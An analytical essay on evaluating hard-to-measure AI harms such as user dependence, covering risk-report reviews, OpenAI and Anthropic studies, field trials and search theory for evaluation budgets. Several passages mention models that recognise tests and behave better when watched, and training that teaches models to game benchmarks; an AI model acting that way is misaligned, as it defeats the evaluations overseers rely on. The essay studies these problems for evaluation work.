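Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose the model with a 10 percent chance of a hidden flaw passes two tests that would each catch half of flawed models. If the second test would still catch half of the flawed models that got past the first, the chance of a flaw falls to about 2.7 percent. If both tests miss the same models, perhaps because those models can tell when they are being tested, the second test adds nothing and the chance stays at about 5.3 percent. Anthropic acknowledges among the report's limitations that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

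METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

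These judgements are consistent. An evaluator can think that a harm is improbable and also think that the evidence would look much the same if it weren't. The reason the risk is low matters most when the next model arrives. If it is low because the current model isn't capable enough to do much damage, the conclusion won't apply to a more capable one. Anthropic would have better grounds for expecting the same methods to work again if good tests had ruled out misalignment.

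Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to Anthropic's feedback.

METR's reviews of another part of Anthropic's reports, on the risks of AI automating research, show how a single word such as "low" can leave out important information. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early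 warning threshold.

Better tests may eventually answer such questions, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure the chance that more powerful AI systems would work against human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to game them. For now, an honest evaluator can often say only that the gravest risks have not been ruled out, and someone still has to decide how to respond.

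### What NIST asks organisations to write down

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, states that an inability to measure a system's risks "does not imply" that the risk is either high or low. This rejects both Yankelovich's third step and the opposite mistake of treating every unmeasured risk as an emergency.

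The framework divides the work into four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities. Under Map, it works out which risks its system poses in the setting where people will use it. Several provisions under the other two functions then apply to risks that it can't measure:

- Measure 1.1 tells the organisation to choose metrics "starting with the most significant AI risks", and to document the risks that it will not or cannot measure.
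- Measure 3.1 asks for staff and procedures to identify unanticipated and emerging risks regularly.
- Measure 3.2 asks it to consider ways of tracking risks that current techniques can't easily assess or for which no metric exists yet.
- Manage 1.4 asks it to document the risks that remain for buyers and users after it has done what it can.

The order of work in Measure 1.1 is important because an organisation that starts with its most significant risks will discover which of them have no metric, while one that starts with the available metrics may never list what they leave out. The distinction between "will not" and "cannot" is also useful, because a developer that has stopped reporting its energy use has to admit that it chose to stop.

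A chatbot company following these provisions would list dependence as a risk, record that it has no good measure of it, and track it roughly, for instance by reading complaints and interviewing a few dozen heavy users each quarter. It would also tell the school that buys the chatbot that the risk remains. None of this requires a score, and the company could still spend most of its evaluation budget on harms it can measure.

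The framework's main weakness is that it is voluntary and doesn't require an organisation to publish what it records. Most of the release reports that Reuel and colleagues examined appeared after January 2023, yet none of them disclosed a missing evaluation. A company might still have kept such a record internally, but that wouldn't help a buyer.

People can also ignore a written record, as they mostly did with the EPA's appendix. It listed the diseases that the agency could not price, so the EPA met the standard of Measure 1.1 long before NIST wrote it. Documentation makes it hard for a company to claim later that a risk never existed, but it doesn't make anyone weigh that risk before a release. Under Manage 1.1, the organisation determines whether development or deployment should go ahead. A company could connect the two provisions by requiring whoever approves a release to respond in writing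 to every unmeasured risk on the list. The Safe Drinking Water Act imposed a similar duty on the EPA, which helped the arsenic rule survive a calculation that appeared to count against it.

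## How hard-to-measure harms become measurable

Harms that an organisation can't measure now can become measurable later. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of unhealthy attachment to it. A few months later, a study by Anthropic and outside researchers rated conversations with Claude for dependence, among other things. Defenders of measurement can use such cases to argue that people who work on easily measured harms build the tools for measuring harder ones. If so, a year spent on jailbreak tests also helps researchers develop future tests of dependence.

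### Building the tool where there is light

The physicist Matt von Hippel gave a general version of this argument in *In Defense of the Streetlight*, a blog post about why physicists study simplified theories that they know don't describe the real universe. Unlike the drunk man looking for his keys under the streetlight, scientists can build equipment. Someone who needs night-vision goggles to search a dark park should assemble them under the streetlight, where it is easier to keep track of the pieces and see the screws, and then take them into the park.

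Von Hippel warns that goggles tested only under a streetlight probably won't be good enough for the park, so the builder will have to adjust them there, where it is again hard to see. But he argues that by then the builder will know how the goggles fit together and can rework them even in the dark. He doesn't defend easy problems in general, because scientists sometimes trick themselves into thinking an easy problem will do when they need to solve a hard one.

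An evaluator who adapts a tool from an easy-to-measure harm to a hard-to-measure one needs a separate way to check that it still works. A bad test of dependence, for example, produces a number just as a good one does. The goggles analogy doesn't capture this problem, because a person wearing bad goggles in a dark park soon notices that they still can't see.

### From a broad idea to a score

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), Jacobs and Wallach recommend that computer scientists adopt measurement modelling, which social scientists use to measure constructs such as ideology or social class. Researchers who use this method state explicitly how the construct relates to what they can observe.

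Even a person's height needs one. If h is the true height and ĥₙ is the nth measurement of it, then:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

The last term, εₙ, is the error in that measurement. If the errors are random and centre on zero, the average gets closer to h as more measurements are taken. But if the heights come from dating websites, where both men and women exaggerate and men exaggerate more, the average of a million profiles will still be too high. Similarly, running a biased test of dependence on a million conversations won't make it accurate.

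Jacobs and Wallach give an example from American healthcare that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues had investigated. Some health systems wanted to offer extra help to the patients with the greatest needs, and used predicted costs as a proxy for those needs. Black patients had cost less than white patients with similar needs because they had less access to care. In one model, only 18 percent of the patients selected for help were Black. If the developers had written down their assumption that costs reflect needs, other people could have challenged it before anyone used the model.

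Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapt a framework from political science for this purpose. It separates the broad concept, the precise definition, the instrument and the scores, and ends with a check on validity. They find that AI researchers often jump from the concept straight to the instrument, which makes it hard to know what a test measures. For dependence, the full sequence might go like this:

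1. Evaluators collect what people mean by the concept. They may have in mind a teenager who can't choose lunch without asking a chatbot, a widower who has stopped phoning his daughter, or a programmer who can't work when the service is down. A blind person who uses a chatbot to read letters also depends on it, but few people would call that a harm.
2. They write a precise definition and list the signs that count. Suppose they define dependence as needing the chatbot for ordinary decisions and using it in place of other people. The signs are asking it about routine choices, distress when it is unavailable, and seeing friends less. This leaves out the programmer, and anyone who has lost a skill without noticing.
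3. They build an instrument, such as an AI model that reads a conversation and rates it from "none" to "severe". The model has only the text, so it will miss a lost friendship unless the user mentions it.
4. They apply the instrument to a sample, such as a random selection of one week's conversations. This leaves out what the same people tell other chatbots, and whether they are getting better or worse.
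5. They check whether the scores mean what they are supposed to mean.

The third step often changes the second. Wallach and colleagues note that feasibility and cost lead evaluators to revise their definitions. If conversations rarely mention friends, friendship is hard to measure, so an evaluator may drop it from the definition. The evaluator may then report a rate of "dependence" that looks sound but covers only half of what people were worried about.

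The final check of the ratings draws on several kinds of evidence. The ratings should agree with careful interviews of the same users and predict something outside the conversation, such as who copes badly during a week without the chatbot. They shouldn't just track hours of use or loneliness. Evaluators should also look at what happens when people use the scores. If a company trains its chatbot to become distant whenever someone writes "I need you", lonely users may learn not to write it, and the measured rate will fall without anyone becoming less dependent.

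Keeping the definition separate from the instrument also lets more people take part. A parent can object that the definition ignores schoolwork, but probably can't find that fault in an AI grader's instructions. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes over definitions are disputes about values, and that people should hold them openly instead of hiding them in mathematics.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

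*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a similar sequence at OpenAI for three kinds of sensitive conversation. The company defined the problem, began to measure it, asked outside experts to review the definitions, changed the model and measured again. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the model's. OpenAI compared the August version of GPT-5 with an October update, using written guides that describe good and bad replies.

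| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing possible signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in replies that broke the guides in real use | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Replies that met the guides in a hard automated test, August version | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| The same test, October version | 92% | 91% | 97% |
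| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million people. The company and its critics can at least dispute a specific figure.

But the estimate is sensitive to detection errors because the signs are so rare. Suppose that 1,000 of every million users are unhealthily attached to the chatbot, and that a detector finds 900 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. It will flag 999 people by mistake, more than half of everyone it flags, and the reported rate will be nearly twice the true one. If the company then halves the number of attached users, the number flagged will fall from about 1,900 to about 1,450, a drop of only 24 percent. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives and that small differences in method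 can change the figures significantly. It also warns that future figures may not be comparable with these, so even a clear trend could be hard to interpret.

The automated tests probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score poorly. A new model with just as many weaknesses, but different ones, would have done better on the same cases. Failures on the emotional reliance test fell by about 95 percent, compared with 80 percent in real use. The clinicians found a smaller improvement, but they were comparing the new model with GPT-4o, so we can't use their figure to determine how much the tests exaggerate.

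The clinicians also agreed with each other on only 71 to 77 percent of the replies they rated. If each had marked a random half of the replies as undesirable, they would have agreed on about 50 percent. A score of 97 percent therefore shows that the model nearly always follows OpenAI's guide, as an AI grader applies it, but not that clinicians would approve of 97 percent of its replies. The grader also makes errors, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) questions how far researchers can trust such graders.

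OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before a release. Having a score hasn't guaranteed progress, but it has let outsiders see a decline. When OpenAI introduced the voice model GPT-Live-1 in July 2026, it reported a score of 0.82 on emotional reliance, down from 0.88 for the previous voice model. The model's other five scores rose or stayed the same.

### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

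In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They were interested in every way AI might disempower people, but privacy restrictions limited them to reading each conversation in isolation, so they chose a form of disempowerment they could look for within a single conversation. By their definition, people are disempowered to the extent that they believe false things, make value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, or act against their own values.

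A conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, in cases such as Claude confirming a delusion, judging who is right in a relationship, or writing every message a user sends to a romantic interest. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The stronger model also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, attachment, vulnerability, and reliance and dependency. Users with severe reliance consulted Claude before almost everything they did, and some asked whether to shower or eat first.

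The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, found in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018 percent, users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These rates are probably too low, because users who regret a message may never tell Claude.

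In the study's separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were above average even when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values, probably because many of them already regretted it. Users can't mark down a harm they haven't noticed, so a company relying on these ratings would have counted some of its most worrying conversations as successes, much as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update.

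The comparison is limited because each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model like those Anthropic uses to represent human preferences in training. On 360 invented prompts, choosing the replies it preferred made little difference to how often replies were disempowering. That result is less alarming than the raw ratings, but it suggests that ordinary training wouldn't remove the problem.

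Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95 percent of the AI ratings were within one level of a human rating. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a grader that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe conversations, which matter most. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise. They also found that disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated, but they couldn't tell whether the models had changed or different users had started leaving ratings.

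More importantly, the study treats dependence as a risk factor, not a harm. By its definition, someone who can't get through the day without Claude is not disempowered if their beliefs are accurate and their actions reflect their values. This view of autonomy is defensible, but many parents would disagree with it.

The results are also hard to compare with OpenAI's because Anthropic counts conversations, while OpenAI counts weekly users and messages. OpenAI's figure for emotional reliance is 0.15 percent of weekly users but only 0.03 percent of messages. A ranking of the two companies by these percentages would therefore mostly reflect the difference in units.

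### Watching what people do next

Evaluators who want to know what happens after a conversation have to study people. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes first-order effects, such as whether a reply is accurate or offensive, from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of people using the system. Benchmarks measure first-order effects. For second-order effects, the paper recommends field testing, in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system in several sessions over days or weeks while evaluators record what they do and ask them about it. It also recommends random assignment. Field testing is slower and more expensive than running a benchmark, and it needs the same ethical safeguards as other research on people.

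NIST has tried a simple version in the pilot of its ARIA programme, described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil et al., 2025). Five organisations submitted seven AI applications, and NIST tested them with scripted prompts, with people trying to make them fail, and with people using them normally.

The pilot is close to von Hippel's workshop under the streetlight, because it used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Testers tried to make a chatbot reveal the plot of a television series, which stood in for leaking private or dangerous information. A meal planner that ignored dietary restrictions stood in for problems with personalisation, such as harmful bias, and a travel guide that invented landmarks stood in for confident falsehoods. NIST (2025) published example results for three applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where a higher score means more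 risk:

| Application | Scripted prompts | People trying to make it fail | People using it normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel guide | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each row covers a different application and task, so only comparisons within a row make sense. The meal planner seemed much riskier with scripted prompts than in normal use, while the television guide seemed safer. But the television test used only three scripted prompts and the meal test only eight, and the scores for normal use also drew on questionnaires, so this is weak evidence about scripted tests in general.

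The pilot showed more about how hard it is to judge conversations. Annotators gave 741 answers on whether an application had broken its rules, and in 111 of them (15 percent) they could not decide, even though the rules concerned things like television spoilers. Users' answers and annotators' labels also produced different risk scores. For normal use of the television guide, the score was 5.00 from users and 3.58 from annotators, while for the meal planner it was 2.03 from users and 3.56 from annotators. If people who read a conversation about meal planning get a different impression from the person who had it, transcripts alone are an unreliable basis for judging emotional dependence.

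ARIA's testers answered questions about trust and whether they would use the application again, but the pilot didn't follow them for months. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. It reports that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being through less contact with people. These outcomes are much closer to what worries parents than a rate of bad replies is.

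However, only 439 of the participants, or 37 percent, returned for the second survey. Suppose 88 of them, or 20 percent, had become dependent. If none of the missing people had, the true rate would be 7 percent, and if all of them had, it would be 70 percent. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but any such correction relies on assumptions about the people who didn't return. And after a year, the companies have usually replaced the models the participants were using.

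Experiments can be quicker. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a four-week randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which the type of conversation and the choice between text and voice affected emotional dependence. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial that assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or play word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had become more of a habit than the companion. Researchers who treated habit as dependence would therefore have concluded that word games were the greater danger, which is a good reason to check that a new measure captures the intended harm.

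### Did the easy harms supply the tools?

OpenAI's release tests fit von Hippel's argument well and are the clearest case of a tool for easy-to-measure harms being extended to harder ones. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the test for emotional reliance appears in the same table as tests for hate, threats and sexual content. All of them use difficult conversations and an AI grader, and all measure the share of replies that don't break the company's policy. Developers who had spent years grading hateful replies already knew how to write a policy, collect hard cases and automate the scoring.

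But because the tool was built to grade replies, it measured dependence, which is a change in a person, as a kind of forbidden reply. This is useful to developers, who can improve the replies, but it covers only the part of the problem that most resembles hate speech, the content of the replies. The surveys and trials that came closer to measuring dependence itself drew little from work on jailbreaks. They used methods from psychology and medicine, where researchers had long studied problems that are hard to measure.

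It is also unclear whether a lack of tools delayed the test. AI graders and difficult test sets were already in use for other harms, so OpenAI could probably have added a simple test sooner. Better techniques made the test easier, but someone still had to decide that the harm deserved one. A company can spend years improving its tools on the harms it already measures and never apply them to others.

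Once a company starts measuring a harm, it can improve its measurements, as von Hippel predicted. OpenAI later explained that its measurements of real use and its difficult test conversations capture different aspects of safety, and began reporting both. In August 2026, it reported on mental health tests in which simulated users respond to what the model says, and on its first tests designed specifically for users under 18. Neither set of tests follows real people, but both are closer to the school's situation than a fixed list of prompts is.

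Harms can also become harder to measure. OpenAI introduced harder tests because its earlier ones had become "relatively saturated", with scores too high to show further progress. If models learn to recognise a test, a measurable harm may become hard to measure again. Some of the work on easy-to-measure harms therefore goes into keeping them measurable, and doesn't help measure the others.

### Harms that stay out of reach

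Some harms are hard to measure for reasons that better tools won't remove. If a harm takes five years to appear, nobody can observe it in a model released last month. Evaluators can only use an early sign as a surrogate, which carries the same risks as using surrogates in medicine.

Rating individual conversations could miss harms to society as a whole, such as people losing trust in photographs or everyone's writing starting to sound the same. Once nearly everyone uses the technology, researchers also have no unexposed group for comparison. They could give a chatbot to some schools and not others, but pupils in one school influence one another, so each additional pupil adds less information. The usual correction divides the number of pupils by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pupils per school and ρ is how alike pupils in the same school are, from 0 to 1. With 50 schools of 200 pupils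 and a ρ of 0.05, the 10,000 pupils provide about as much information as 913 unconnected people. Schwartz and colleagues concede that even evaluations with thousands of participants "do not automatically ladder up to societal insights", and NIST has left effects on the workforce to a possible later expansion of ARIA.

Researchers may have all the data they want about a contested harm and still disagree about what it shows. *The User-In-Context Framework* cites a survey in which attachment to an AI companion was associated with greater well-being but also with a less clear sense of self. Readers might disagree about whether that attachment is a comfort or a harm, and a larger survey wouldn't settle the matter. Evaluators can still report well-being and sense of self separately, and publish a rate for each competing definition of dependence. If they combine the two results into one score, they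 have to decide how much well-being makes up for a weaker sense of self, and most people who read the score won't know that anyone made that decision.

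## How to divide an evaluation budget between measurable and hard-to-measure harms

Some harms will stay hard to measure for years, so an evaluator has to decide how much of this year's budget to spend on them. The drunk man looking for his keys faces a simpler version of this decision. Under a rule from search theory, the mathematics of looking for lost or hidden things, he should sometimes start under the streetlight even though he probably dropped the keys in the park.

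### A rule for where to look first

For each place, the rule uses the probability p that the keys are there, the chance q that one search would find them if they are, and the time t the search takes.

priority = p × q ÷ t

The man should search the place with the highest priority, update the probabilities if he finds nothing, and repeat. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, shows that this minimises the average time to find the object, and credits Blackwell and Black with finding the result independently. For example, if two searches take an hour each, the man should begin with the one more likely to succeed, because he can skip the second if the first succeeds.

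In the joke, the man knows he lost his keys in the park, so he has no reason to search anywhere else. Suppose instead that he is unsure and that each search takes an hour.

| | Streetlight | Park |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the keys are there | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of finding them in an hour, if they are there | 90% | 10% |
| Priority in the first hour | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Probability after one failed hour under the light | 2.4% | 97.6% |
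| Priority in the second hour | 0.022 | 0.098 |

He should start under the light, where an hour's search is more than twice as likely to find the keys as an hour in the park. If he finds nothing, the probability that the keys are under the light falls from 20 percent to 2.4 percent, because he would have found them nine times out of ten if they were there. (Only 2 of the original 20 points remain, against 80 for the park, and 2 out of 82 is 2.4 percent.) He should then search the park for 15 hours before spending a second hour under the light.

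It was therefore rational for him to search under the light first, but only for an hour. Searching there first rather than second saves him six minutes on average, but staying for a second hour before trying the park adds about 22 minutes.

If he had thought there was less than a 10 percent chance that the keys were under the light, he should have gone straight to the park. At exactly 10 percent, neither place is a better start, so someone who wanted to waste his time could hide the keys in the park nine times out of ten. Unlike the keys, some AI failures move in response to the search. If a company trains its chatbot against a published benchmark, or a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, the remaining failures will tend to be in places where evaluators haven't looked.

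### What a failed search is worth

The rule depends on knowing how good each search is, which a searcher can badly misjudge. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, with 228 people on board. Investigators worked out that the wreckage lay within 40 nautical miles of the plane's last known position. Ships listened for the beacons on the two flight recorders for 31 days and heard nothing. Sonar searches in 2009 and 2010 also failed.

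*Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes the map the French investigators then requested of where the wreck might be. The map combined three scenarios, weighted 35, 35 and 30 percent by judgement. Each location's probability was then lowered according to how likely the failed searches were to have found a wreck there. Searchers used the map in 2011 and found the wreck within a week.

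The beacons had failed, and *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that the ships had apparently already listened for them over the crash site. If the later searchers had ruled out the areas already searched, they would have missed the wreck.

A hypothetical example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the wreck is in a certain area, and the ships would have a 90 percent chance of hearing working beacons there. If they hear nothing, the probability that the wreck is there falls to about 9 percent. But if there is also a one-in-four chance that both beacons are dead, the probability falls only to about 25 percent, and the area may still be the best place to search.

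An evaluator who runs ten benchmarks and finds nothing could make the same mistake if all ten miss the same failures. Evaluators can check for this by planting known failures, for example by training a copy of the model to misbehave, and counting how many the benchmarks detect. Without this check, they may move their budget away from a harm they failed to detect.

Stone and colleagues had to rely on judgement because they couldn't repeat the crash to measure how often the plane landed in each place. They later wrote that they should probably have treated one of the three scenarios differently. But they had published the weights, so other people could see what the map depended on. Evaluators who have to guess how bad an unmeasured harm is can publish their guesses too. Such a guess differs from the arbitrary number in Yankelovich's second step if they label it as a guess, use it only to decide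 where to look next, and keep it out of any safety score.

### Two teams and two harms

Evaluators keep searching after they find one harm, so they need a slightly different version of the rule. They can estimate how much harm the next team would remove per dollar, rather than the chance of finding the keys in the next hour. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose an evaluator can pay for two equally expensive teams. An error gap does 10 units of harm. The first team to work on it would remove 30 percent of that, or 3 units, and a second would remove half as much, or 1.5 units. Dependence does 100 units of harm, but nobody knows much about reducing it, so each team would remove only 2 percent, or 2 units.

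The first team should work on the error gap, although dependence is ten times as harmful, because it would remove 3 units of harm there and only 2 by working on dependence. The second team should work on dependence, where it would remove 2 units, compared with 1.5 more from the error gap. Together they remove 5 units, compared with 4.5 if both work on the error gap and 4 if both work on dependence. An evaluator who keeps both teams on the error gap because the first one did well is ignoring the falling return, like the drunk who stays under the streetlight for a second hour after finding nothing in the first.

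This assumes the two kinds of work are separate. If reducing the error gap also reduced dependence, the second team might do better to stay, but this would need evidence. A bonus for improving the score would also tend to keep the second team where it was, as the multitask model predicts.

The answer is fragile, because halving or doubling either guess about dependence changes it.

| Harm from dependence | Share removed by each team | Units removed by each team | Best use of two teams |
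|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 2 | One on each harm |
| 50 | 2% | 1 | Both on the error gap |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | Both on the error gap |
| 200 | 2% | 4 | Both on dependence |
| 100 | 4% | 4 | Both on dependence |

Few people could estimate an unmeasured harm to within a factor of two, let alone how much a team would reduce it. Harms also lack a common unit, so someone has to decide how many misclassified faces are as bad as one teenager dependent on AI. USC Viterbi's *Your Company Could be Buying the Wrong Information* (2026) reports the researcher Abbas's argument that the study of such decisions has largely ignored outcomes that aren't purely financial, such as those of a public health survey or a housing policy. Benchmarks can't determine how to weigh one harm against another, so the people who set the budget have to decide, preferably in public.

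A wrong guess sometimes makes little difference. If dependence work really removes 2 units per team, putting both teams on the error gap loses only a tenth of the possible benefit. If it removes 8 per team, the same choice removes 4.5 units instead of 16. Evaluators should worry most about neglecting a harm that is both large and easier to reduce than they thought.

### Paying to improve a guess

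When the best plan depends so heavily on a guess, it may be worth paying to improve the guess first. Decision analysts call this benefit the value of information. *How to Measure Anything*, a review of the consultant Douglas Hubbard's book of the same name, gives the example of an advertising campaign that will earn $40 million if it works and lose $5 million if it fails. Experts put the chance of failure at 40 percent, so the company should run the campaign. A perfect forecast would save it $5 million four times out of ten, which makes the forecast worth up to $2 million. The forecast would be worth nothing if the company were going to run the campaign regardless.

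An evaluator can do the same calculation for dependence. Suppose each team working on it might remove 0.2, 2 or 8 units, and that the evaluator thinks these are equally likely. The average is 3.4, so without further information the best plan is to put both teams on dependence, which removes 6.8 units on average. If a pilot study revealed the true figure first, the evaluator could choose the best plan in each case:

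- If the figure is 0.2, both teams work on the error gap and remove 4.5 units.
- If it is 2, the teams split up and remove 5.
- If it is 8, both work on dependence and remove 16.

The average rises to 8.5, so the pilot study is worth up to 1.7 units, more than a second team would remove by working on the error gap. A real study would provide imperfect information, and Hubbard often aims to spend about 10 percent of the value of perfect information on a measurement. Even so, a few weeks of interviews could easily be a better use of the budget than another year of refining the benchmark.

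People can also abuse such estimates to win a budget argument by imagining a larger harm. If the evaluator replaces the 8 with 80, the average rises to about 27, and both teams should work on dependence regardless of what anyone learns about the error gap. One defence is to ask people who propose a very high figure what inexpensive study would lower it, and then fund that study before moving whole teams.

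Hubbard thinks people overestimate how much data they need. In Analytics' *Explaining 'How to Measure Anything'* (2014), Hubbard and a co-author write that they have never found anything truly impossible to measure. They count any observation that reduces uncertainty as a measurement, which is a much weaker standard than a repeatable score. Even five interviews can meet it. If an evaluator asks five randomly chosen heavy users how many decisions they put to a chatbot last week, there is about a 94 percent chance that the median for all heavy users lies between the lowest and highest answers. The median falls outside that range only if all five users are on the same side of it, which has a probability of 2 × (½)⁵, or about 6 percent. The users also have to answer honestly, and the result wouldn't show whether the chatbot had caused the habit. But an evaluator who started with no estimate would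 learn whether the typical number is closer to three decisions a week or thirty.

### Organisations that measure what they already know

Hubbard claims that organisations usually do the opposite. By 1999, Hubbard had analysed about 20 large investments in information technology, each with 40 to 80 uncertain quantities, such as the initial cost and how quickly staff would adopt a new system. Most of the quantities had an information value of zero, because learning more about them couldn't have changed the decision. The quantities with high information value were routinely ones the client had never measured, and clients spent the most time measuring quantities with little or no information value. Hubbard calls this the measurement inversion, and Analytics reports the same pattern across more than 80 decisions in many industries.

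A British insurer employed three or four people full-time to estimate the size of software projects by counting "function points", a measure of complexity. It had records for more than 300 projects. When Hubbard compared the estimates with the work the projects actually took, they were on average no more accurate than the project managers' first guesses.

This evidence comes from one consultant's practice, not a general study of organisations. Hubbard's firm sells these calculations, and the companies that hire it probably have unusually difficult decisions to make. Part of the inversion is also to be expected, because a company that has measured something for years already knows a lot about it. The next measurement will add little, even if the first ones were an excellent use of money. An AI company that has tracked harmful replies for three years should expect this and check whether another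 year of the same test could change any decision.

Hubbard mainly blames misconceptions about measurement, which a book can correct. *Missing Measurements*, a blog post about Hubbard's finding, suggests that companies may also not want the information. Its author had tried to sell companies prediction markets, in which staff bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Companies often opposed markets on the most informative topics and chose safer ones. The markets were especially good at predicting whether projects would miss their deadlines, but few companies wanted that forecast, and those that tried it usually stopped, even after dramatic successes. One possible reason is that managers of failed projects like to be able to say that nobody could have foreseen the failure.

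A company may leave dependence unmeasured because a clear result would be awkward, just as some developers stopped reporting the energy they use. If so, calculating the value of the information won't persuade the people who most need persuading. Outsiders can check whether the company has declined to run even cheap studies. A company that says no good measure of dependence exists, but has never interviewed twenty users, probably has some other reason for not measuring it.

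### Why sensible choices can leave a gap

A whole field can neglect the same harm even if no company is avoiding an awkward answer and every evaluator calculates correctly. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) explains how, using a model, an experiment and a study of genetic research.

In the model, several people take turns choosing among projects of unknown value over two periods. After each period, everyone learns the value of every project that someone tried. Several people can choose the same project without reducing one another's reward. In one of the paper's examples, there are five people and five projects, and each project has a 70 percent chance of being worth 0, a 10 percent chance of being worth 6, and a 20 percent chance of being worth 15.

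If nobody knows anything at the start, the five people try five different projects, and in the second period they all choose the best one found. Each earns 14.6 on average. Now suppose everyone learns in advance that one project is worth 6. Choosing it twice earns 12 for certain. Someone who tries an unknown project first expects to earn 3.6 in the first period, a loss of 2.4. They also have a 20 percent chance of finding a project worth 9 more in the second period, an expected gain of 1.8. Because the expected gain is smaller than the loss, nobody explores, and each person earns 12 instead of 14.6.

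Each choice is rational, but the first explorer's discovery would also be worth 1.8 to each of the other four, who would be what economists call free riders. The group would gain 9 from an exploration that costs 2.4, but the person deciding whether to explore gets only a fifth of the gain.

The information would help if someone could direct four people to explore while the fifth took the known project. The average would then be about 15.4, higher than with no information at all. The harmful effect also disappears if the best projects are either common enough that people look for them on their own or so rare that looking isn't worthwhile even for the group.

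Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model in an online game. In each round, a group of five chose among five mountains, each hiding a topaz (60 percent chance), a ruby (20 percent) or a diamond (20 percent). In a typical round, a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. Some groups saw what one mountain contained before they started. The main version had 120 players and 480 rounds.

| What the group saw first | Share of hidden mountains explored | Earnings, as a share of the maximum | Groups that found a diamond, if there was one |
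|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 73% | 100% |
| A topaz | 89% | 75% | 100% |
| A ruby | 45% | 68% | 46% |
| A diamond | 3% | 99% | 100% |

After adjusting for differences between sessions and rounds, Hoelzemann and colleagues found that seeing a ruby cut a group's earnings by about 5 percent and its chance of finding a diamond by 56 percentage points. Groups that saw a ruby earned more than the uninformed groups in the first period, then lost more than that advantage in the second. Some people kept exploring after seeing a ruby, although the model predicts that nobody would. Players who disliked risk were the least likely to do so.

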